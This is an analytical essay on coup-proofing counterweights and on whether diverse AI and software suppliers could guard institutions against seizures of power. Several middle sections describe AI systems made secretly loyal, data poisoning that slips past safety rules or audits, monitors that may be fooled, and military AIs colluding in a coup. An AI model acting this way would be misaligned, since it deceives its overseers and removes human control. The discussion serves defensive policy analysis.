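Datasets rarely include plots that officers abandon, which can distort success rates. For example, officers might plot 20 coups against each of two rulers. Against the ruler with no counterweight, ten go ahead and five succeed. Against the ruler with a strong guard, only the five best-prepared go ahead and three succeed. The guard has prevented two successful coups, but the success rate among attempts is 60% instead of 50%. To reduce this problem, Powell used a two-stage model that estimates first whether an attempt occurs and then whether it succeeds.

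Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A ruler who hears rumours of a plot may create a guard, and if the plot then went ahead for unrelated reasons, the guard would appear to have provoked it. Similarly, if rulers who created guards faced twice the normal danger and the guards cut it in half, the data would show no effect on coup attempts. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges that she can't rule out this sort of explanation. It is less of a problem for her finding about success rates, since rulers in more danger would presumably face stronger plots, which would make counterweights look less effective than they are.

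Jin tries to improve the measurement by combining several signs of coup-proofing into one score for 76 countries from 1965 to 2005, using a method that allows some signs to be more informative than others. The signs include extra security forces, civilian ministers, purges and cuts in military spending. Jin counts spending cuts as coup-proofing because they deprive plotters of resources, whereas Powell found that higher spending per soldier discouraged coup attempts, so researchers could disagree about whether a cut represents more coup-proofing or less.

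Broader tests have not settled the question. *When to Expect a Coup D'État* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt 2016) tested 66 proposed causes of coups in more than three million versions of a statistical model. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. In a note on De Bruin's book, Gutmann is unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups and asks how her results on coup success would change with different measures. Powell's dissertation found no clear effect of growth on coup attempts, so the standard economic explanation is also disputed.

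Together, the studies provide fairly good evidence that counterweights help defeat coups but weak evidence that they deter them. De Bruin's result on coup success is the strongest evidence because she recorded who commanded each force and where it was deployed, the factors that should matter according to the theory.

All of this concerns traditional military coups. De Bruin did not study self-coups, in which a ruler already in office illegally takes more power. A guard that answers only to the ruler does not protect against a self-coup and may well help the ruler carry it out.

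### When rulers can risk a new force

If creating a counterweight can provoke the army, rulers have reason to time it carefully. Jin explains that researchers disagree about when rulers coup-proof. Some think they do it when the danger of a coup is rising, while others think they wait until the danger has fallen and the army is less able to retaliate.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) argues that timing is essential for dictators who divide their forces despite a serious risk of military retaliation. It focuses on the period after a failed coup, when the boldest plotters may be in prison or exile and the remaining officers have to prove their loyalty. This could give the ruler an opening to create a new guard, because those officers are badly placed to object.

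Assad used such an opening in 1984, though to reduce a counterweight instead of creating one. About two months after Rifaat backed down, Assad put him and other senior officers on a plane to Moscow and told them to wait there for instructions. He then cut the Defence Companies to a regular army division, lowered their pay to army levels and moved some of the soldiers to forces he trusted more. Rifaat moved to Geneva.

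Albrecht found that officers often attempt coups soon after power changes hands, which is also when a new ruler has the fewest loyal troops. Waiting to build a guard leaves the ruler exposed to the existing army, but building one at once may provoke that army.

### Weaker armies

Counterbalancing can make a country worse at fighting wars. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that coup-proofing damages leadership, initiative and coordination between units. They predicted that the more a country coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the worse it would do in battle, and tested this on wars from those years. Powell (2014) cites their work in *Regime vulnerability and the diversionary threat of force* as evidence that counterbalancing reduces combat effectiveness, and adds that counterbalancing takes resources from the regular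 army.

Individual guard units are often good, and they tend to have newer weapons, better pay and longer-serving soldiers. According to Quinlivan, the trouble arises when senior commanders have to make separate forces work together. In Iraq, for example, the army's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

Protecting a ruler this way can weaken an army in war, as it did Syria's in the 1973 war with Israel. Egypt and Syria had both just received several hundred modern T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the Republican Guard and two divisions that it held in reserve, so its first assault used older tanks, and the T-62s joined the battle after the advantage of surprise had gone. The Republican Guard fought as a single brigade and seems to have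 lost much of its T-62 force in one attack.

Powell found in his dissertation that leaders who coup-proof are less likely to start disputes with other states.

Weak armies also struggle against rebels. In *Trading coups for civil war*, Powell (2014) found that more counterweights significantly worsened a state's prospects in civil conflict, and suggested that some leaders can tolerate an insurgency or even benefit from one. In his dissertation, he ties this to fear of the army, finding that authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when they counterbalanced heavily and were at high risk of a coup.

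Outsiders may not notice the weakness until a war begins. In 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State routed much of Iraq's army, even though, as Powell (2017) points out in *Leader survival strategies*, every quantitative measure of military strength would have favoured the Iraqi government. Powell also discusses Mali, where soldiers complained in 2012 that the government was not giving them the means to fight rebels in the north. Their president allegedly cared more about staying in power. Soldiers overthrew him that March, so keeping the army poorly equipped did not protect him from a coup.

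Saddam Hussein and the Assad family avoided being overthrown by their own officers. An American-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Hafez al-Assad's son Bashar in December 2024.

### From coup to civil war

Counterweights are useful because they can resist a coup, but their resistance can also start a war. A coup against a united army may end quickly, because soldiers who think the plotters have won have little reason to fight. If a separate force near the palace resists, there are two armed sides in the capital. De Bruin (2019) reports in *Will there be blood* that just under half of all coup attempts involve deaths.

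De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, estimates that about a quarter of civil wars begin when a state's security forces split after a failed coup. Most coup attempts do not lead to civil war, but De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes it more likely that they will. She compares a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with a 1965 attempt there that escalated into civil war.

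Whether a defense against coups has succeeded depends partly on who is judging. Coup statistics count a coup that a loyal guard defeats after a year of fighting as a failure, the same as one that collapses in an afternoon. The ruler may be satisfied with either result, but people living in the capital would probably prefer the quick collapse, and some might have preferred the plotters to win.

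## Whether independent suppliers can play the part of independent forces

Someone who wants to seize a modern state has to deal with its payment systems, communications and databases as well as its soldiers. If independent armed forces help to defeat coups, independent software suppliers might help too. The argument has three steps:

1. To seize power, a plotter must capture or neutralise several institutions at about the same time.
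2. If those institutions use separate suppliers, the plotter needs a separate capture for each.
3. Separate suppliers therefore make a seizure harder.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is the main attempt to apply this reasoning to AI. It concerns future systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could replace soldiers. A provider's leaders could make such systems secretly loyal to themselves. The report therefore recommends that militaries use AI from several independent providers, so that no provider could stage a coup by subverting its own systems. It also warns against merging a country's AI development into one project. The government and military would then depend on that project for all their AI, and any secret loyalty or security flaw would be in every system they used.

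### How much a plotter has to capture

Plotters rarely need to control every institution. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Simply limiting each supplier's share may therefore not prevent a coup. *War Claude*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the US military use several AIs, including one it develops itself, with none controlling close to half the forces. Judging by past coups, even a tenth could be too much if those forces were stationed in the capital and nobody was ready to oppose them.

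Neutralising an institution is also easier than capturing it. An attacker who controls one supplier's drones doesn't need to control the other suppliers' drones if they won't start. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of capture in a year and a further 20% chance that the attacker merely knocks it out, all independent of one another. The chance that the attacker captures all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance that the attacker captures at least one and leaves none of the others working is

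0.3³ − 0.2³ = 1.9%

A government that wants its suppliers to act as counterweights has to protect them against outages as well as compromise, although an outage on its own gives nobody control.

### Whether separate suppliers need separate captures

Two suppliers may share a library, a chip or a cloud service, and one attack on it may then compromise both. They may also use the same AI to design their products. Forethought recommends having several makers of autonomous weapons, which it calls balance of production, but adds that this won't help if all the makers use one project's AI to design or pilot the weapons. That project could then subvert every weapon without interfering with any of the factories.

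*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack on ordinary software in 2028, when a few AI coding agents write nearly all new American code. Chinese spies poison the training data of one agent so that it adds subtle flaws when it recognises an American customer's code. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the flawed software, and the spies use the flaws to break into many of them at once. A ministry that bought from three competing software houses would have gained no protection from this attack if all three used that agent. Its lists of software components might not reveal this shared dependence, because a coding agent is a tool and does not appear in the finished product.

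A second supplier does not necessarily provide a second design. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025) reports that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Defense Department required at least two factories to be able to make critical electronic components, and it recommends a similar policy for the chips that run AI. A second factory protects the buyer if the first burns down, but if both work from the same drawings, a flaw in the drawings affects every chip.

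An attacker may not need to capture each supplier separately, even if the suppliers have nothing in common. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists four ways to take over a military's AI: political subversion, backdoors, instructions added by insiders, and cyberattack. The last three usually have to succeed at each supplier. Political subversion may not, since one official with enough authority can give orders to all the suppliers.

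The second step therefore holds best against an outside attacker, and only when the suppliers have little in common. Even then, making a joint compromise harder may not reduce the number of attempts, because counterweights seem to make coups fail more often without reducing how often officers attempt them.

### Command, recruitment and position

A successful counterweight has its own chain of command, loyal recruits, and a position near the places a plotter must seize. Each has a rough equivalent in software.

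| Feature of a counterweight | Equivalent in software | How a plotter could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate command | Who holds administrator rights and sends updates | Capture one account that administers every supplier's product |
| Loyal recruits | Who writes the code, and where the training data comes from | Place an insider or poison the data |
| Position | Which critical functions the product controls | Ignore it, if it controls nothing important |

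**Command** is the easiest of these to overlook. A government could buy from three suppliers but let one IT department administer all three systems, much like placing the presidential guard under the defence ministry. The supplier also has some command over its product. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a vendor can change what a military is able to decide by altering its policies, updating its model or withdrawing service. It cites purchasing guidance that stresses testing each new version before use and keeping the right to return to an old one. These safeguards would let the institution reject a supplier's changes, but only if it can tell a bad version from a good one.

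AI looks weakest in recruitment. Rulers tried to fill their guards with people they trusted, but AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text by strangers. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route for tampering with a model. They report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text let users get around the model's safety rules. He worked alone. A company can filter its data, much as a ruler vets officers, but the data includes far more text than anyone could read.

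A supplier's position depends on what its product can do. A second brand of word processor adds little protection if a single login service still controls access to every system. An institution should start with the functions a plotter would need, such as moving money, sending orders, publishing official statements and deciding who can log in.

Military forces can be independent while using the same equipment, but institutions also need different software to be independent. Iraq's Republican Guard could use the same model of tank as the army because capturing one tank doesn't give anyone control of the others. An attack that compromises one copy of a program typically compromises the others too, as *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (2018) assumes in its model of security spending. One exploit could therefore compromise two ministries that run the same software,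 even if each has its own administrators, as separate forces have their own commanders.

### Software does not resist

Counterweights seem to defeat coups mainly because their soldiers have reasons to fight, and most software has no such reasons. If a plotter takes control of the finance ministry's supplier, the central bank's software keeps running as usual.

People have to supply the resistance. Someone must notice the seizure, someone must have the authority to respond, and the institution must be able to work without the captured system. If each condition independently has a 70% chance of being met, all three are met only 34% of the time. A second supplier improves the odds of the third, and perhaps of the first if its records reveal a discrepancy. It doesn't give anyone the authority to act, but a government could settle that in advance through law and procedure for much less than the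 price of a second system.

Forethought also proposes remote off-switches for autonomous weapons, controlled by people and independent of the AI's judgement. With these, a few people could stop a seizure of power after it began. But whoever captured the switches could turn off the loyal systems and leave the disloyal ones running, so each supplier's weapons would need a separate switch controlled by different people.

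AI could be a partial exception, because developers can train a model to refuse some orders and report suspicious ones. Forethought suggests that if several projects have similarly capable systems, those systems could monitor one another where the stakes are high. This is the closest thing in software to Iraq's overlapping security agencies. Monitoring also has an advantage over testing a model before purchase, because the monitor only has to recognise a harmful action in time to stop it, rather than find a secret loyalty in advance.

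Independent suppliers may still find it difficult to check one another's models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train open models to have simple secret loyalties that escape audits based only on the models' answers. A rival company's monitor would usually see only the answers too. It may also be lenient towards a model that resembles it, and may be unable to interpret what a much more capable model is doing.

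Mutual monitoring therefore needs several companies at about the same level, and they may not stay level. In *Could a company overpower nations*, Ajeya Cotra notes that the leading companies have been within a few months of each other, but argues that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Everyone might then have to rely on the leader's AI for protection against that same AI. She thinks it would be hard to keep several companies level on purpose, and that a closer race would leave them less time to make their systems safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company.

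AI systems from different suppliers might also join forces. A commenter on *War Claude* expects that the most capable military AI could persuade the others to join it in a coup. Cotra raises a similar possibility for the AIs of rival countries, if training has left both hostile to human control. This is speculative, but human plotters also try to win over the commanders of rival forces. It would be sensible to limit communication between different suppliers' AIs.

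### Copies turn together

A plotter who wins over a general still has to worry about the general's troops. Suppose a battalion has 1,000 soldiers, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing to take part and raising the alarm. At least one will almost certainly refuse, and on average ten will. If 1,000 drones run copies of one model that has a 1% chance of refusing, there is a 99% chance that none refuses. Real soldiers influence each other, so the contrast is less extreme, but a soldier can still have doubts that the others don't share, while copies of a program don't differ in this way.

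The same is true of advice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army has AI advisers from several providers, but most officers use the best one. Plotters hack it and have every copy tell its user that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded, so officers who might have resisted stay at their desks. Plotters in older coups used broadcasting stations for the same purpose, but the hacked advisers can also answer each officer's questions individually.

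A list of approved suppliers can overstate diversity because it doesn't show how many officers use each one. If 80% of officers use one adviser and 10% use each of two others, the effective number of suppliers is 1 / (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or about 1.5. A government that wants three independent advisers would have to assign them instead of letting everyone choose the favourite, and some officers would then get a worse one.

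Independent software suppliers are in some ways safer than independent armed forces. If two payment systems disagree, the payment is delayed, whereas a standoff between two armed forces in a capital can become a civil war. Introducing a new supplier is also less dangerous than introducing a new guard, because the existing supplier may lobby or sue but has no troops with which to overthrow the government.

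### Products have to work together

A ruler can keep the guard and the army apart in peacetime, and even discourage their officers from meeting, but software products usually have to exchange files, logins and messages all day. A compromise might spread through any of these connections, so a second product that is badly separated from the first can be less a check on it than another way in for attackers.

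The quality of each product matters too. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a survey of the field, cautions that adding variety with poor components may not improve security. The commenter on *War Claude* makes the same objection to military AI, arguing that the models with the weakest cybersecurity would become weak spots for the whole military. Whether this is right depends on what a captured model could control. If it controlled only its own drones, the damage would be limited to what those drones could do, but if it could send orders through a shared command network, the whole military would be only as secure as its weakest supplier.

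### Four ways to arrange three suppliers

The effect of all this is easiest to see with three institutions, such as a finance ministry, a central bank and an audit office, and three suppliers. Each supplier has an independent 10% chance of compromise in a year. The government could arrange them in four ways:

- All three institutions share one supplier, and the other two get no business.
- Each institution has its own supplier.
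- Every institution uses all three suppliers, and an attacker who captures any one of them gets in. This happens if, for example, each institution gives three AI assistants full access to the same systems.
- Every institution uses all three suppliers, but acts only when at least two of the three systems agree.

Under the last arrangement, an attacker has to capture at least two suppliers. The chance of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

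| Arrangement | At least one institution falls | At least two fall | All three fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared supplier | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One supplier each | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| All three everywhere, any one opens | 27.1% | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| All three everywhere, two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The last three rows use the same suppliers with the same risks, but the chance of losing all three institutions ranges from 0.1% to 27.1%. The placement of diversity matters as much as its amount. A government that bought three products and put them all in every office could be nearly three times as likely to lose everything as one that had stayed with a single supplier. (If the suppliers had the 2% common shock described earlier, the chance of losing all three would rise to about 2% with one supplier each and to about 3.9% with voting.)

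The best arrangement depends on how many of the three institutions the plotter must control. If the plotter needs all three, giving each its own supplier is by far the safest. If any one is enough, separate suppliers are nearly three times as dangerous as a shared supplier, and voting is much better. If the plotter needs two, separate suppliers and voting are equally good.

The table does not show that voting protects actions but not secrets. All three systems have to read the information before they can vote on it, so an attacker who captures one supplier can read every institution's files, though they still can't approve a false payment. The chance that an attacker captures at least one supplier is 27.1% a year. Requiring all three systems to agree would reduce the chance of a false approval to 0.1%, but anyone who captured a single supplier could then block every decision.

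prue proposes a looser version of voting, in which officials compare the outputs of several different models before making critical decisions. That suits written advice, which a computer can't easily count as votes, but the official must have time to read all the answers and the confidence to disagree with them.

Institutions that already check one another can get much of the benefit of voting without sharing their secrets. Suppose a large payment needs approval from both the finance ministry and the central bank, which use different suppliers. A plotter must capture both suppliers to send a false payment. If each supplier has an independent 10% chance of being captured in a given year, both are captured in 1% of years. Each supplier sees only its own customer's files. This works only if the central bank checks the payment against its own records instead of accepting whatever the ministry's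 system sends.

An institution's reason for buying several products affects which arrangement it ends up with. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that relying on one AI model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His main reason was that the leading model changes so often that any one model may fall behind. He added that different models suit different missions. These are good reasons to offer staff a choice of models, but that choice does not act as a check. If every model can read the same files, the arrangement is closer to the third than the fourth in how well it protects secrets.

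### Three suppliers on one cloud

Suppose the three institutions each have their own supplier, but all three suppliers run on one cloud, and anyone who captures it controls all three institutions. If the cloud has a 5% yearly chance of compromise, the chance of losing all three institutions rises from 0.1% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. With majority voting, where losing two institutions is enough, the chance of failure rises from 2.8% to about 7.7%. In both cases, the shared cloud removes most of the benefit of having three suppliers.

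The US military's Maven Smart System, which it uses to choose targets, has a similar structure. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, explain that the data company Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. The platform holds the data, and language models from OpenAI and other companies are among its tools. Someone who controlled such a platform might not need to compromise any of the models, because they could change the data the models receive or alter their answers before the officer sees them.

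Suppliers may also depend on the same hardware. prue notes that nearly all advanced AI ran on Nvidia's chips in 2025, so a flaw in the chips' built-in software could affect systems from several companies. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* notes that the leading providers are all in one or two jurisdictions. For countries that buy AI from abroad, this means a foreign government that could compel one provider could probably compel the others in its jurisdiction.

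A shared platform can make it easier to replace one model with another, which helps if a supplier withdraws its service, so using one isn't always a mistake. An institution could keep the platform but send its most dangerous decisions through a system that doesn't run on it.

### Two suppliers with one owner

Two companies in the same group may have different programmers, code and data centres, which could make them almost as independent as unrelated companies against an outside hacker. But using both gives no protection against their owner, who can give orders to both. For example, an army that used Starlink for its communications and Grok for its analysis would have two very different products from companies that Elon Musk controls.

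Two suppliers under a common authority are like two regiments under one general. Having a second regiment helps against a coup led by a colonel, but not against one led by the general. An institution should therefore count its independent suppliers separately for each threat. It might have three if the threat is hackers, two if it is a corrupt owner, and one if it is a foreign government.

Ownership can also change after the contract is signed. If one supplier buys another, two independent forces become one, even if the software stays the same. A contract could let the institution leave without penalty after a takeover, but the institution would still need another independent supplier to switch to.

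### A leader with lawful authority

Separate suppliers offer little protection against a head of government who already commands every institution they supply, just as a presidential guard offers no protection against the president. Such a leader does not have to capture any supplier, because officials will install software and administrators will grant access when ordered to.

A supplier can refuse to cooperate, but the customer may be able to replace it. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, so it designated the company a supply chain risk and began moving its work to other providers. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that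 by September Michael put the move at about 90% complete. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion that month, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). In October a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026).

This was a dispute about contract terms, not a coup, and both sides had a serious case. Michael argued that one private company should not set the rules for the US military, and a company that could switch off an army would itself be a danger. But the dispute shows that having several suppliers strengthens the customer. Fudan University, describing the eight companies that the Pentagon has cleared for its classified networks, similarly says that using several providers shifts the power to set limits on use. A government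 needs this advantage over a rogue supplier, but a rogue head of government would want it too.

Refusal becomes a weaker safeguard as the number of suppliers grows, because a leader needs only one to comply. Suppose a leader asks for help with something plainly illegal, and each supplier has an independent 80% chance of refusing. With eight suppliers, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the leader finds a willing supplier 83% of the time. Suppliers' refusals can reliably stop the leader only if they all follow the same rule, which is one reason Forethought wants laws and contracts to require AI systems to obey the law whoever provides them. It also proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders to large groups of weapons could require several officials' approval, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

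Supplier diversity can still help protect institutions outside the leader's authority. If a court or an election commission chooses its own supplier, employs its own administrators and controls its own budget, the head of government can't simply order a change to its software. A separate supplier that answers to the leader's IT department would leave the court just as exposed as before.

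## What diversity costs and who pays

A court with its own supplier, administrators and budget is harder to capture through the rest of the government, but somebody has to pay for this separation. Dave Aucsmith's 2003 reply to Dan Geer in *Monoculture* begins, "Diversity has a cost." Aucsmith wrote that businesses had for years added up what it costs to buy, run and maintain a system, and that security is only one more item to weigh. Schneier expects an IT department that runs half Windows and half Linux to pay more than it would for one system, but less than twice as much, because some of the skills overlap. Neither gives a figure, and a general one wouldn't help much because the cost depends on the institution's size and how closely its products have to work together.

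### The bill for a second product

A buyer who splits an order between two makers may lose the bulk discount on both halves. Connecting the second product to the buyer's other systems can cost more than its licences. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he couldn't simply turn on other AI models after falling out with Anthropic because classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on", according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*.

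Getting a model approved takes time even for less sensitive systems. In mid-June OpenAI expected ChatGPT to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified AI work, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Approval doesn't make a product fully useful either. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with a paid AI subscription at home took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not yet run agents or work inside an email inbox. An institution that approves five models without properly connecting any of them gets little benefit from all the testing it paid for.

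Each product also needs people who know it well. Suppose a court wants two specialists for every product, so that one can go on holiday. It needs two people for one product and six for three, even if the total work hardly changes. A ministry with 200 specialists could divide them among three products at little extra cost. Small institutions can avoid most of this cost if each runs a single product, different from its neighbours', though they then can't borrow each other's staff.

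Patching gets slower when the same staff look after more products. Suppose each product needs ten urgent patches a year, and a team that knows one product well installs each patch in three days. The average computer then has a known hole for 30 days a year. If the team divides the computers among three products, it has 30 patches to install and may take six days over each. Each computer still needs only ten of them, but the average computer is now exposed for 60 days. The US Air Force cut patching from 57 days to less than three with a standard set-up, so an organisation that gives up standardisation may lose a lot of speed.

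Testing can grow much faster than the number of products. With three operating systems, three office suites and three login services, there are 27 possible combinations, and a new version of any one product means testing nine of them again. An institution can avoid most of this testing by fixing which products go together. With three complete sets of software, it has only three combinations to test, and keeping the sets apart also gives an intruder fewer ways to move between them.

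Supplier diversity may also make it harder to hold anyone responsible when something goes wrong. Tech Policy Press raises this concern about countries that buy military AI from several foreign companies. If one company's model picks a target from data that another company's model has sorted, and the strike kills civilians, each company can blame the other.

Each additional supplier enlarges an institution's attack surface by adding another update channel, more administrator accounts and more outsiders with access. Invoices don't show this added risk, but the institution later suffers more frequent break-ins.

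Uniformity also has costs that buyers tend to leave out. Geer compared it to a single-crop farm, which needs more and more fertiliser, pesticide and inspection to stay productive. The farm looks profitable as long as something like clean water is free. He argued that the labour of system administrators is the equivalent hidden subsidy for computers. A fair comparison would count both licences and administrators' emergency work after each mass attack as costs of the common platform.

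### Common standards and common flaws

Different products can exchange documents only through translators or a shared format. If six institutions use six different formats, they need 15 translators, one for each pair. Each translator has to read files that strangers may have written, and many attacks start with such a file. If all six agree on one standard format, each product needs to handle only that format, so there are six pieces of code to get right instead of 15. But a flaw in the standard would then affect all six institutions.

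Schneier accepts some monoculture because everyone has to use the internet's basic protocols, web pages and PDF files, and anyone too different from everyone else couldn't be on the internet at all. Separate implementations of a standard help, but he says they don't protect you completely.

One partial answer is to require separate implementations. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's protocols, requires at least two independent implementations that work together before it gives a protocol its highest status. This requirement is mainly meant to show that the specification is clear enough for two teams to follow. It also means that buyers start with a choice of code, although nearly all of them can still choose the same one.

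Institutions can also limit what they share. A payment message with fixed fields for the amount, the account and the date gives an attacker much less to exploit than a document that can carry a program. The finance ministry and the central bank may need to share payment instructions every minute, but they probably don't need to share a login service. A smaller common standard is also easier to check. This is less convenient for staff, who can no longer open any file from anywhere.

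Scott Bradner edited the 1996 version of the task force's rules, so he knew the value of separate implementations, but he still called warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". In *Just how is this news?* (Bradner, 2004), he calculates that an organisation with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from a new virus, but says it would struggle to find more than three such systems. He adds that, judging by history, companies would not replace Microsoft however many holes researchers found, and that any replacement would become a more attractive target.

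This is a good objection to relying on diversity to stop worms, but it is weaker for institutions that check one another. A government that wants its finance ministry and its auditor to fail separately needs only two products, and two usually exist.

### When diversity pays for itself

Whether diversity is worth its price depends mostly on how bad it would be to lose all the institutions at once. In an example with three institutions, losing one costs 1 unit (say, £50 million), losing two costs 2, and losing all three costs L. Each supplier has a 10% chance of being compromised in a year.

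If the institutions share one supplier, they lose everything in 10% of years, so the expected cost is 0.1 × L.

If each has its own supplier and the suppliers are independent, there are three ways to lose something:

- exactly one falls in 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 24.3% of years, at a cost of 1;
- exactly two fall in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of years, at a cost of 2;
- all three fall in 0.1³ = 0.1% of years, at a cost of L.

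The expected cost is 0.243 + 0.054 + 0.001L, or 0.297 + 0.001L. Diversity is cheaper when

0.1L > 0.297 + 0.001L, which means L > 3

If losing all three institutions at once is even slightly worse than losing them separately, diversity is beneficial before counting its running costs. That condition is easily met, but the conclusion assumes that a shared supplier is no safer than the others.

Given Schneier's point about expertise, a single supplier might be safer than each separate one. If all three institutions pool their specialists and halve the single supplier's risk to 5%, its expected loss falls to 0.05L, and separate suppliers have a lower expected loss only if L exceeds about 6.1. If 2 percentage points of each separate supplier's 10% risk also come from a common shock, such as a flaw in a library that all three use, their expected loss becomes about 0.238 + 0.0205L, and the threshold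 rises to about 8.1.

The last column of the table adds running costs of 0.1 units a year for the extra staff, testing and integration.

| Assumptions | Diversity pays if L exceeds | With running costs of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal risks, independent suppliers | 3 | about 4 |
| Shared supplier's risk halved to 5% | about 6.1 | about 8.1 |
| Shared supplier at 5%, separate suppliers with a 2% common shock | about 8.1 | about 11.5 |

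The common shock raises the first threshold here only because the shared supplier also has better security. If that supplier's risk stayed at 10%, the shock would make diversity worth less, but L would still only have to exceed 3, because the shock changes how losses cluster and not their average number.

Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of institutions lost, so that losing two does 4 units of harm and losing all three does 9. On the last row's assumptions, average harm is nearly the same with one supplier (0.45 units a year) as with three (about 0.46), before counting any running costs. For three ordinary offices that could help each other through a crisis, a single well-defended supplier might be the better choice.

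Diversity can be worth much more for institutions that are supposed to stop a seizure of power. If losing all three would be 100 times as bad as losing one, the expected loss would be 5 units a year with a shared supplier and about 2.3 with separate suppliers. It would then be worth paying up to 2.7 units a year for diversity, or £135 million if a unit is £50 million. If losing all three would be only 10 times as bad, it would be worth paying up to about £2.8 million a year.

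Nobody has the data to estimate L for a finance ministry, a central bank and an audit office, so these thresholds can't settle the question, but they do make it easier to argue about. Someone who opposes paying for separate suppliers should be willing to say either that losing all three institutions would be less than about ten times as bad as losing one, or that the single supplier would be far safer.

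### Who saves and who bears the risk

Even if diversity is cheaper for a country as a whole, each institution may be better off on the common platform. Suppose three institutions have separate, independent suppliers, and each could save 0.1 units a year by moving to the same supplier. Each would still have a 10% chance of compromise. Each director sees a saving and no extra risk to their own institution, so all three move.

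Together they save 0.3 units a year. If L is 20, though, the expected cost of compromise rises from about 0.32 units to 2. The country takes on nearly 1.7 units of extra expected cost to save 0.3, and that extra cost doesn't appear in any of the three budgets. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it.

If the move also halved each institution's own risk, each director would gain 0.15 units a year by moving, 0.1 from the saving and 0.05 from the lower risk. The expected cost to the country would still rise, from 0.32 to 1. To outweigh the directors' gain, the government would have to pay each institution slightly more than 0.15 units a year to keep its own supplier, or a little over 0.45 in total.

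Users of a minority product may also prefer that everyone else stay with the market leader, because a small market share attracts fewer attackers. Bradner, who liked Macs, admitted that in his selfish moods he wanted them to settle at 15 to 20% of the market, enough to keep Apple in business without attracting too many attackers. This protection would disappear if everyone switched to Macs.

Computers that fail at the same time are out of use for longer because they have to wait their turn for repair. Suppose one technician needs an hour to repair each computer. If 100 computers fail on different days, each is back in an hour. If they all fail at once, the last one is out of use for 100 hours and the average wait is about 50. A firm that counts the convenience of compatible software but not this extra downtime will buy too much of the same software.

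Insurance could in principle make buyers pay for the risk they add. Böhme and Kataria's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (2006) distinguishes correlation within a firm, where one attack brings down many of its computers, from correlation across firms, where one attack hits many of an insurer's customers. Insider attacks have high correlation within firms and low correlation across them, because a dishonest employee can do great damage inside one company but rarely affects others. Worms can have high correlation both within and across firms. Correlation within a firm affects whether it wants insurance, and correlation across firms affects what the insurer has to charge.

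An example shows why the price rises so much. An insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing £1 million, so it expects to pay £10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a reserve of £20 million will fall short less than once in 500 years. If all the customers depend on one supplier and suffer their losses in the same year, the insurer will owe £1 billion in one year out of 100, on average, and nothing in the others.

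If keeping money in reserve costs 5% a year, the first insurer needs about £11,000 a year from each customer and the second needs about £60,000, although the average claim is the same. An insurer that could tell which customers shared a supplier could charge them more, and some of them would switch suppliers. To set that price, the insurer would need to know how strongly losses are correlated. Böhme and Kataria made rough estimates using networks of decoy computers that record attacks. This is a sensible start, but attacks on decoys are a poor guide to rare supplier compromises.

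Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013), in *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks*, argue that when one firm's security affects another's, firms often spend the wrong amount on it, and insurance doesn't correct this. They examine two alternatives, sharing losses through a pool and hiring an outside company to manage security. The outside company might take better account of how one customer's weakness affects the rest, but it would also be a new shared supplier with access to all of them.

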